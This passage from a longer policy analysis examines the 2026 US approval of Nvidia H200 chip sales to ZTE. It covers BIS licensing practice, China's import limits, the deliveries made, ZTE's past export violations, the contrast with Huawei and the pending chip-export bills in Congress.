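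Neither reply explains how New Matrix passed. Penalties and new officers help BIS catch violations after chips have shipped, but the complaint was about what it checked beforehand. BIS may know things about New Matrix that reporters do not, and it generally keeps licensing decisions confidential, so it could have a good answer it has not given.

Nvidia said that its licences came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". Its spokesman John Rizzo also argued that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. But organisations do buy from a hostile country when its products are better. The Telecommunications Company of Iran, majority-owned by a consortium under the Revolutionary Guard, bought American equipment through ZTE despite a US embargo.

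Teter went further than Rizzo. When asked about reports that the two firms might be smuggling fronts, he questioned whether preventing diversion inside China mattered at all. His view has some merit, since policing which company owns the hardware may achieve little if the army can use the models that commercial companies train. But if so, most of the January rule's conditions on buyers are pointless, and BIS used those conditions to justify the sales. Teter also indicated that in 2025 he might not have taken a failure to locate up to 50 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling, and an exporter with that attitude is a weak first check on diversion.

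The complaint about New Matrix does not apply to ZTE in the same way. BIS has been investigating or supervising ZTE for well over a decade, so if it approved the sale, it almost certainly knew who the buyer was. How much weight BIS gave to ZTE's past violations is unknown.

### China's import limits

The Chinese government did more than BIS to limit the number of chips. In January 2026 it agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s, with the first shipments meant for three unnamed internet companies, according to a Reuters report relayed by Engadget. But The Deep Dive says that Chinese customs blocked every shipment after the US rule came out, and that by March Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the factory capacity to its next generation, Vera Rubin. When the approvals became public in May, Chinese companies still did not place orders.

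China wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, but there were not enough. Liu reported in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia* that officials planned to let some of the country's largest AI companies buy a small number of H200s to ease the shortage. Reuters' sources said that by mid-July some Chinese cloud companies were telling clients that they might soon get the chips.

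By August, China was issuing import licences case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had a US allowance of up to 100,000 chips and had to keep most of it outside mainland China. Beijing wanted the hardware in Hong Kong, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*.

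Hong Kong was one of the few places that could suit both governments. US export rules have treated it as part of China since 2020, so BIS could consider H200 shipments there case by case. Beijing could accept chips in Hong Kong because they were close enough for Chinese companies to use but did not count as imports to the mainland.

A Chinese buyer therefore needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments. BIS was supposed to screen for military use and diversion. China was rationing foreign chips to the companies that needed them most, which favoured the big AI developers. ZTE trains its own language models, but it is a much smaller AI developer than ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent, and there is no public sign that it obtained a Chinese import licence.

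### What Nvidia delivered

On the day Reuters reported ZTE's approval, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that H200 shipments to China had begun but were "very few". AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) also reports him saying that Congress had received a confidential list of the applications and their status. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that he called the number of chips "trivial", in an account that covers Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

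Nvidia's sales figures support him. H200 shipments to customers based in China brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July, according to AiSeek. BIS had also marked the approved licences "Approved, not shipped" in the records that Mast released, though those records probably date from May and so don't show what happened later.

The first sizeable deliveries came in August. The Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks, and that other Chinese groups expected similar amounts soon. For Tencent, that was less than 7% of the chips BIS had approved by May. If Nvidia did stop making H200s for China in March, these chips presumably came from existing stock.

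Nvidia's sales to China then grew to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. If H200s accounted for most of that, Nvidia probably sold far more than the 20,000 chips known from August.

According to Times of AI, Reuters reported in early November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If all 600,000 had sold for $2.4 billion, each would have cost $4,000, which is implausibly cheap for an H200. The estimate may be too high, or some of the chips may have been unsold stock held by Nvidia or its distributors. Even if 600,000 chips were in Hong Kong, Chinese companies were not necessarily using them all.

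Later that month, Nvidia responded to the committee's records by saying, "Despite receiving some licenses, we have since stopped shipping H200s to China." The halt did not cancel the licences, so Nvidia could presumably resume deliveries under any that remain valid if China relaxed its limits.

### Whether any H200s reached ZTE

The known deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent. There is no positive evidence that ZTE received or owns any of the other chips, but it could, because Kessler did not say publicly who received the few that Nvidia shipped before mid-July, and the owners of the chips in Hong Kong are not publicly known. The Times reported in November that even Baidu, BYD and Tesla's Shanghai business, which each had approval for tens of thousands of chips, had not used up their quotas.

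Unless BIS had approved ZTE well before July, the company had at most four months between Reuters' report and the halt to obtain a Chinese import licence and take delivery. It would have been competing for a small supply with companies the Chinese government had more reason to favour. ZTE has most likely received few or no H200s under its US approval.

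## Whether the ZTE approval marked a change in US policy

The ZTE approval probably resulted from an earlier change in US policy rather than marking a new one. Liu called Trump's December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales "a major shift", and BIS wrote the decision into a rule six months before Reuters reported that ZTE could buy the chips. But until that report, outsiders did not know whether BIS would clear a company that had pleaded guilty to breaking US export law.

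Public comment on the ZTE decision has been very thin. Reuters did not mention the guilty plea or the 2018 ban in its report. Neither did Ferreira, who presented ZTE as a big maker of network equipment that, like most technology companies, needed chips for its AI plans. No prominent official or analyst seems to have argued that clearing ZTE changed US policy. A critic who wanted to argue it could do so like this:

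1. ZTE has a serious record of export violations.
2. A record like that used to keep a company from buying advanced American chips.
3. BIS approved ZTE anyway.
4. So US policy has changed.

### ZTE's record and its access to chips

ZTE's record is serious but old. The company admitted 380 export violations and then lied to BIS while on probation. The last illegal shipment it admitted took place more than ten years before the H200 report.

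It is much harder to show that ZTE's record of violations previously kept it from getting advanced chips. The table compares its access to Nvidia's best data-centre chips with that of a similar Chinese company with no violations.

| Period | ZTE | Similar company with a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 8–24 March 2016 | Only with a licence, which BIS would normally refuse | Generally free to buy |
| March 2016 to April 2018 | Generally free to buy | Generally free to buy |
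| April to July 2018 | Banned | Generally free to buy |
| July 2018 to October 2022 | Generally free to buy | Generally free to buy |
| October 2022 to January 2026 | At most, slower versions | At most, slower versions |
| Since January 2026 | H200s, if BIS approves | H200s, if BIS approves |

ZTE's conduct therefore put it at a disadvantage for 105 days in about ten years. For much of 2020–2022, it could have bought Nvidia's A100. After the October 2022 controls took effect, a clean record would not have helped it buy one.

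A critic could reply that ZTE's earlier freedom to buy chips was not a sign of trust. Between 2018 and 2022 Nvidia's chip sales to China mostly needed no licence, so BIS did not choose the buyers. In 2026 officials had to approve each sale of a chip they still considered sensitive, and one might expect them to clear a convicted exporter among the last. This argument is better, but it depends on how much BIS cares about a buyer's past.

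### What weight BIS gives to past violations

The January rule requires exporters to certify to the Bureau of Industry and Security that a sale meets the rule's conditions. None of those conditions concerns a buyer's past convictions, settlements or bans, so ZTE's history does not disqualify it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still take that history into account. Its general regulations on licence applications require it to consider "the reliability of each party to the transaction" and any available intelligence. ZTE's lies to BIS are relevant to its reliability, but the phrase leaves officials a lot of discretion. They could refuse ZTE a licence because of its violations involving Iran, or decide that eight years of supervision had made up for them.

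ZTE is arguably a safer buyer than some companies with no record of violations. The BIS coordinator supervises it, and it could lose $400 million and all its American suppliers if it commits another violation. A company as new as New Matrix has had little time to commit violations, so its clean record means very little. But ZTE lied in 2017 under a similar threat, and the coordinator's term ends in June 2028, when any H200s ZTE had bought could still have years of use left.

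The January rule made a buyer's reliability matter more. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) had described its broader controls as "more durable and effective" than relying on particular entities and case-by-case reviews. Broad controls spare officials from judging each Chinese company. For the H200, BIS went back to judging them individually, and ZTE is probably the approved buyer with the worst known export record.

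#### No public explanation

No US official appears to have explained the ZTE decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on the day the news came out, but Shepardson and Freifeld's Reuters report on the hearing includes no comment from him on ZTE. Some lawmakers may know more than the public, because Congress has the confidential list of applications.

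The government has explained only its general policy. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tied the new rule to Trump's announcement about "approved customers", without saying what would make a customer acceptable. It is therefore unclear whether officials weighed ZTE's violations and decided that other considerations mattered more, or paid the violations little attention. Either would be consistent with step 3 of the critic's argument, but only the second would suggest that BIS had stopped caring about such records.

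### The wider range of buyers

Reuters noted that the known buyers were no longer only big internet groups and electronics distributors, which is better evidence of a change in practice. BIS can loosen a policy by approving more kinds of company, without rewriting it. However, the January rule never reserved H200s for internet companies, and ZTE's supplier may just have applied later than the others.

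Critics of H200 sales have focused on buyers' links to the Chinese military rather than their compliance with export law. Months before the ZTE report, the news site Domino Theory described such concerns about Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek. It cited a letter in which John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, reportedly said that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek improve models later used to assist the Chinese military.

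Chris McGuire, a former US official who specialises in technology competition with China, made a similar criticism after the House committee released the licence records. According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), he found it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips had gone to companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. His percentage is correct for chips that BIS approved (272,000 of 879,868), but most of those chips had probably not been shipped. His criticism does not apply to ZTE, which is not on the Pentagon's list, even though two state-owned defence groups have stakes in ZTE's largest shareholder.

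Trump's reprieve for ZTE in 2018 is another reason to doubt that leniency towards the company was new, but the two cases differ. ZTE paid $1 billion and replaced its leadership in 2018 to regain the access that other Chinese companies already had. The 2026 licence allowed it to buy a restricted chip, and there is no public evidence that Trump, Xi or ZTE bargained over the licence.

### Why BIS treats Huawei differently

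Huawei has been on the Entity List since May 2019, so no exporter can get case-by-case review for an H200 sale that involves it. BIS listed Huawei after US prosecutors accused it of crimes including violating sanctions on Iran and obstructing justice. Huawei pleaded not guilty. ZTE had by then admitted to much the same conduct, so a worse proven record can't explain Huawei's stricter treatment.

The US has treated ZTE and Huawei differently partly because the two companies responded differently to the charges against them. ZTE pleaded guilty, paid penalties and accepted outside supervision, and the committee that controls the Entity List voted to remove it. Huawei fought the charges and never reached a comparable settlement with BIS. A company that confesses and then complies can regain access to US exports, which gives other companies a reason to settle.

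American officials also had strategic reasons to be tougher on Huawei, which is much larger than ZTE and makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. The Trump administration and Nvidia have defended H200 sales as a way to keep Chinese customers from turning to Huawei. That reasoning supports selling to ZTE, which might otherwise buy Huawei's chips, but not helping Huawei. No official seems to have given this as the reason for clearing ZTE, but it explains the different treatment of the two companies better than their histories do.

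Presidential favour doesn't fully explain it either. Trump suggested in 2019 that a trade deal might include Huawei, as he had done with ZTE a year earlier, but Huawei stayed on the Entity List.

For ordinary goods, the gap between the two companies is smaller than it looks, because BIS licenses some sales to companies on the Entity List. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in the committee's *McCaul Shares Updated Data on Tech Transferred to Blacklisted Chinese Companies* that BIS had approved more than $23 billion of licences for blacklisted companies in China. Being on the list makes much more difference for the H200.

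It therefore matters which companies BIS adds to the list. In November 2026 a growing number of lawmakers were criticising Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the administration's refusal to add dozens of Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). If BIS is holding back for diplomatic or commercial reasons, a company's absence from the list is weak evidence that it is a safe customer.

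### The Nvidia affair of November 2026

In late October 2026 The New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was the target of a suspected Chinese intelligence operation. Huang then acknowledged a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based computing company. US authorities suspect the executive of spying for China, which Beijing denies. A letter of 11 November to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and two other senior officials, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), says Megaspeed has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's AI chips since June 2024. It also says that the Justice Department is reportedly investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and that senior officials reportedly received a memo about the suspected operation before Trump visited China in May. Huang resigned on 12 November, according to *Calls for Nvidia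 probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026). *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump assured it that Huang was not a security risk.

Nothing public connects the affair to ZTE's approval, but it drew much more attention to how BIS had been licensing Nvidia's chips. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said there was "a developing consensus" in Congress for limiting chip exports to China. Reuters reported that White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked Lutnick to testify on 10 December.

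Some Republicans also blamed their own party. Representative Don Bacon said in a television discussion taped on 3 December that Congress had to find out what Nvidia had sold to China and who had approved it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia and National Security* (2026). He said Republicans had mostly acted as a rubber stamp for two years and that this had hurt them in November's elections. Representative Mike Turner complained that the administration was withholding information and that the House had shut its Intelligence Committee out of the inquiry.

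### The chip-export bills

On the day Huang resigned, the chairmen of three House committees said the affair showed why Congress should pass four chip bills as part of the annual defence bill (Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026)). The campaign for the bills began well before the scandal. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) had reported a move to add three of them to the defence bill in July, three days after the ZTE news.

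| Bill | What it would do | Likely effect on a licence like ZTE's |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | None, if H200s stay under case-by-case review |
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track the location of advanced AI chips, to prevent smuggling | Nvidia might have to track H200s it sold to ZTE |
| Remote Access Security Act | Help the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres | None on chips in China, but ZTE might lose an alternative |
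| Match Act | Press US allies to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China | None directly |

#### How the AI Overwatch Act changed

The original AI Overwatch Act could have affected ZTE much more. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025 in response to Trump's H200 decision. His draft required the government to notify Congress if a chip at least as capable as Nvidia's H20 was to be sold to an adversary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). The H200 far exceeds that threshold. The process was modelled on congressional oversight of arms sales and gave lawmakers 30 days to consider a sale, so they could have debated ZTE's record before Nvidia shipped anything.

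By December 2026 the bill's main purpose was to keep Blackwell-class chips out of China. Faisal (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, notes that Washington still allows H200 sales case by case. Trump had not opened Blackwell sales to China when he approved the H200, so the ban would mostly stop him from doing so later. If the final text still gives Congress a right to review H200 sales, the bill could matter more to ZTE than the table suggests.

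#### Where the bills stand in December

None of the four bills had become law by early December. By mid-October, the House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a separate version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Mollenkamp reported in November that a proposed amendment to the Senate bill would ban exports of certain very powerful chips to countries of concern and require a way to check whether chips had been diverted.

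Scott then signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one congressional leaders needed to attach three bills to the defence bill, with the AI Overwatch Act as the centrepiece. The House chairmen had asked for four, so at least one may have to wait. Negotiators had not released the defence bill's text by 4 December, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

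Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, opposed including the chip measures in the defence bill because he thought they would harm the American AI chip industry (Tiahrt 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). But the bills have a better chance than the attempt to restore the ZTE ban through the 2018 defence bill. Negotiators dropped that attempt after the White House lobbied against it. Leaders of both chambers have now agreed to include export controls, which they made easier by leaving the H200 sales that Trump approved largely alone.

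#### What the bills would leave to BIS

The Chip Security Act comes closest to addressing what ZTE did wrong, because location tracking could reveal whether an H200 sold to Shenzhen had been moved to Tehran. Tracking would be much less useful for detecting military use inside China, because a chip can stay in the same building while its owner rents it to someone else.

None of the four bills, as lawmakers and reporters have described them, would require BIS to consider a buyer's past violations. BIS can already do so, and it could also put ZTE back on the Entity List, or revoke ZTE's licences if the company breaks its 2018 settlement. For now, Nvidia's decision to stop shipping H200s to China is a bigger obstacle to ZTE than any of the bills.
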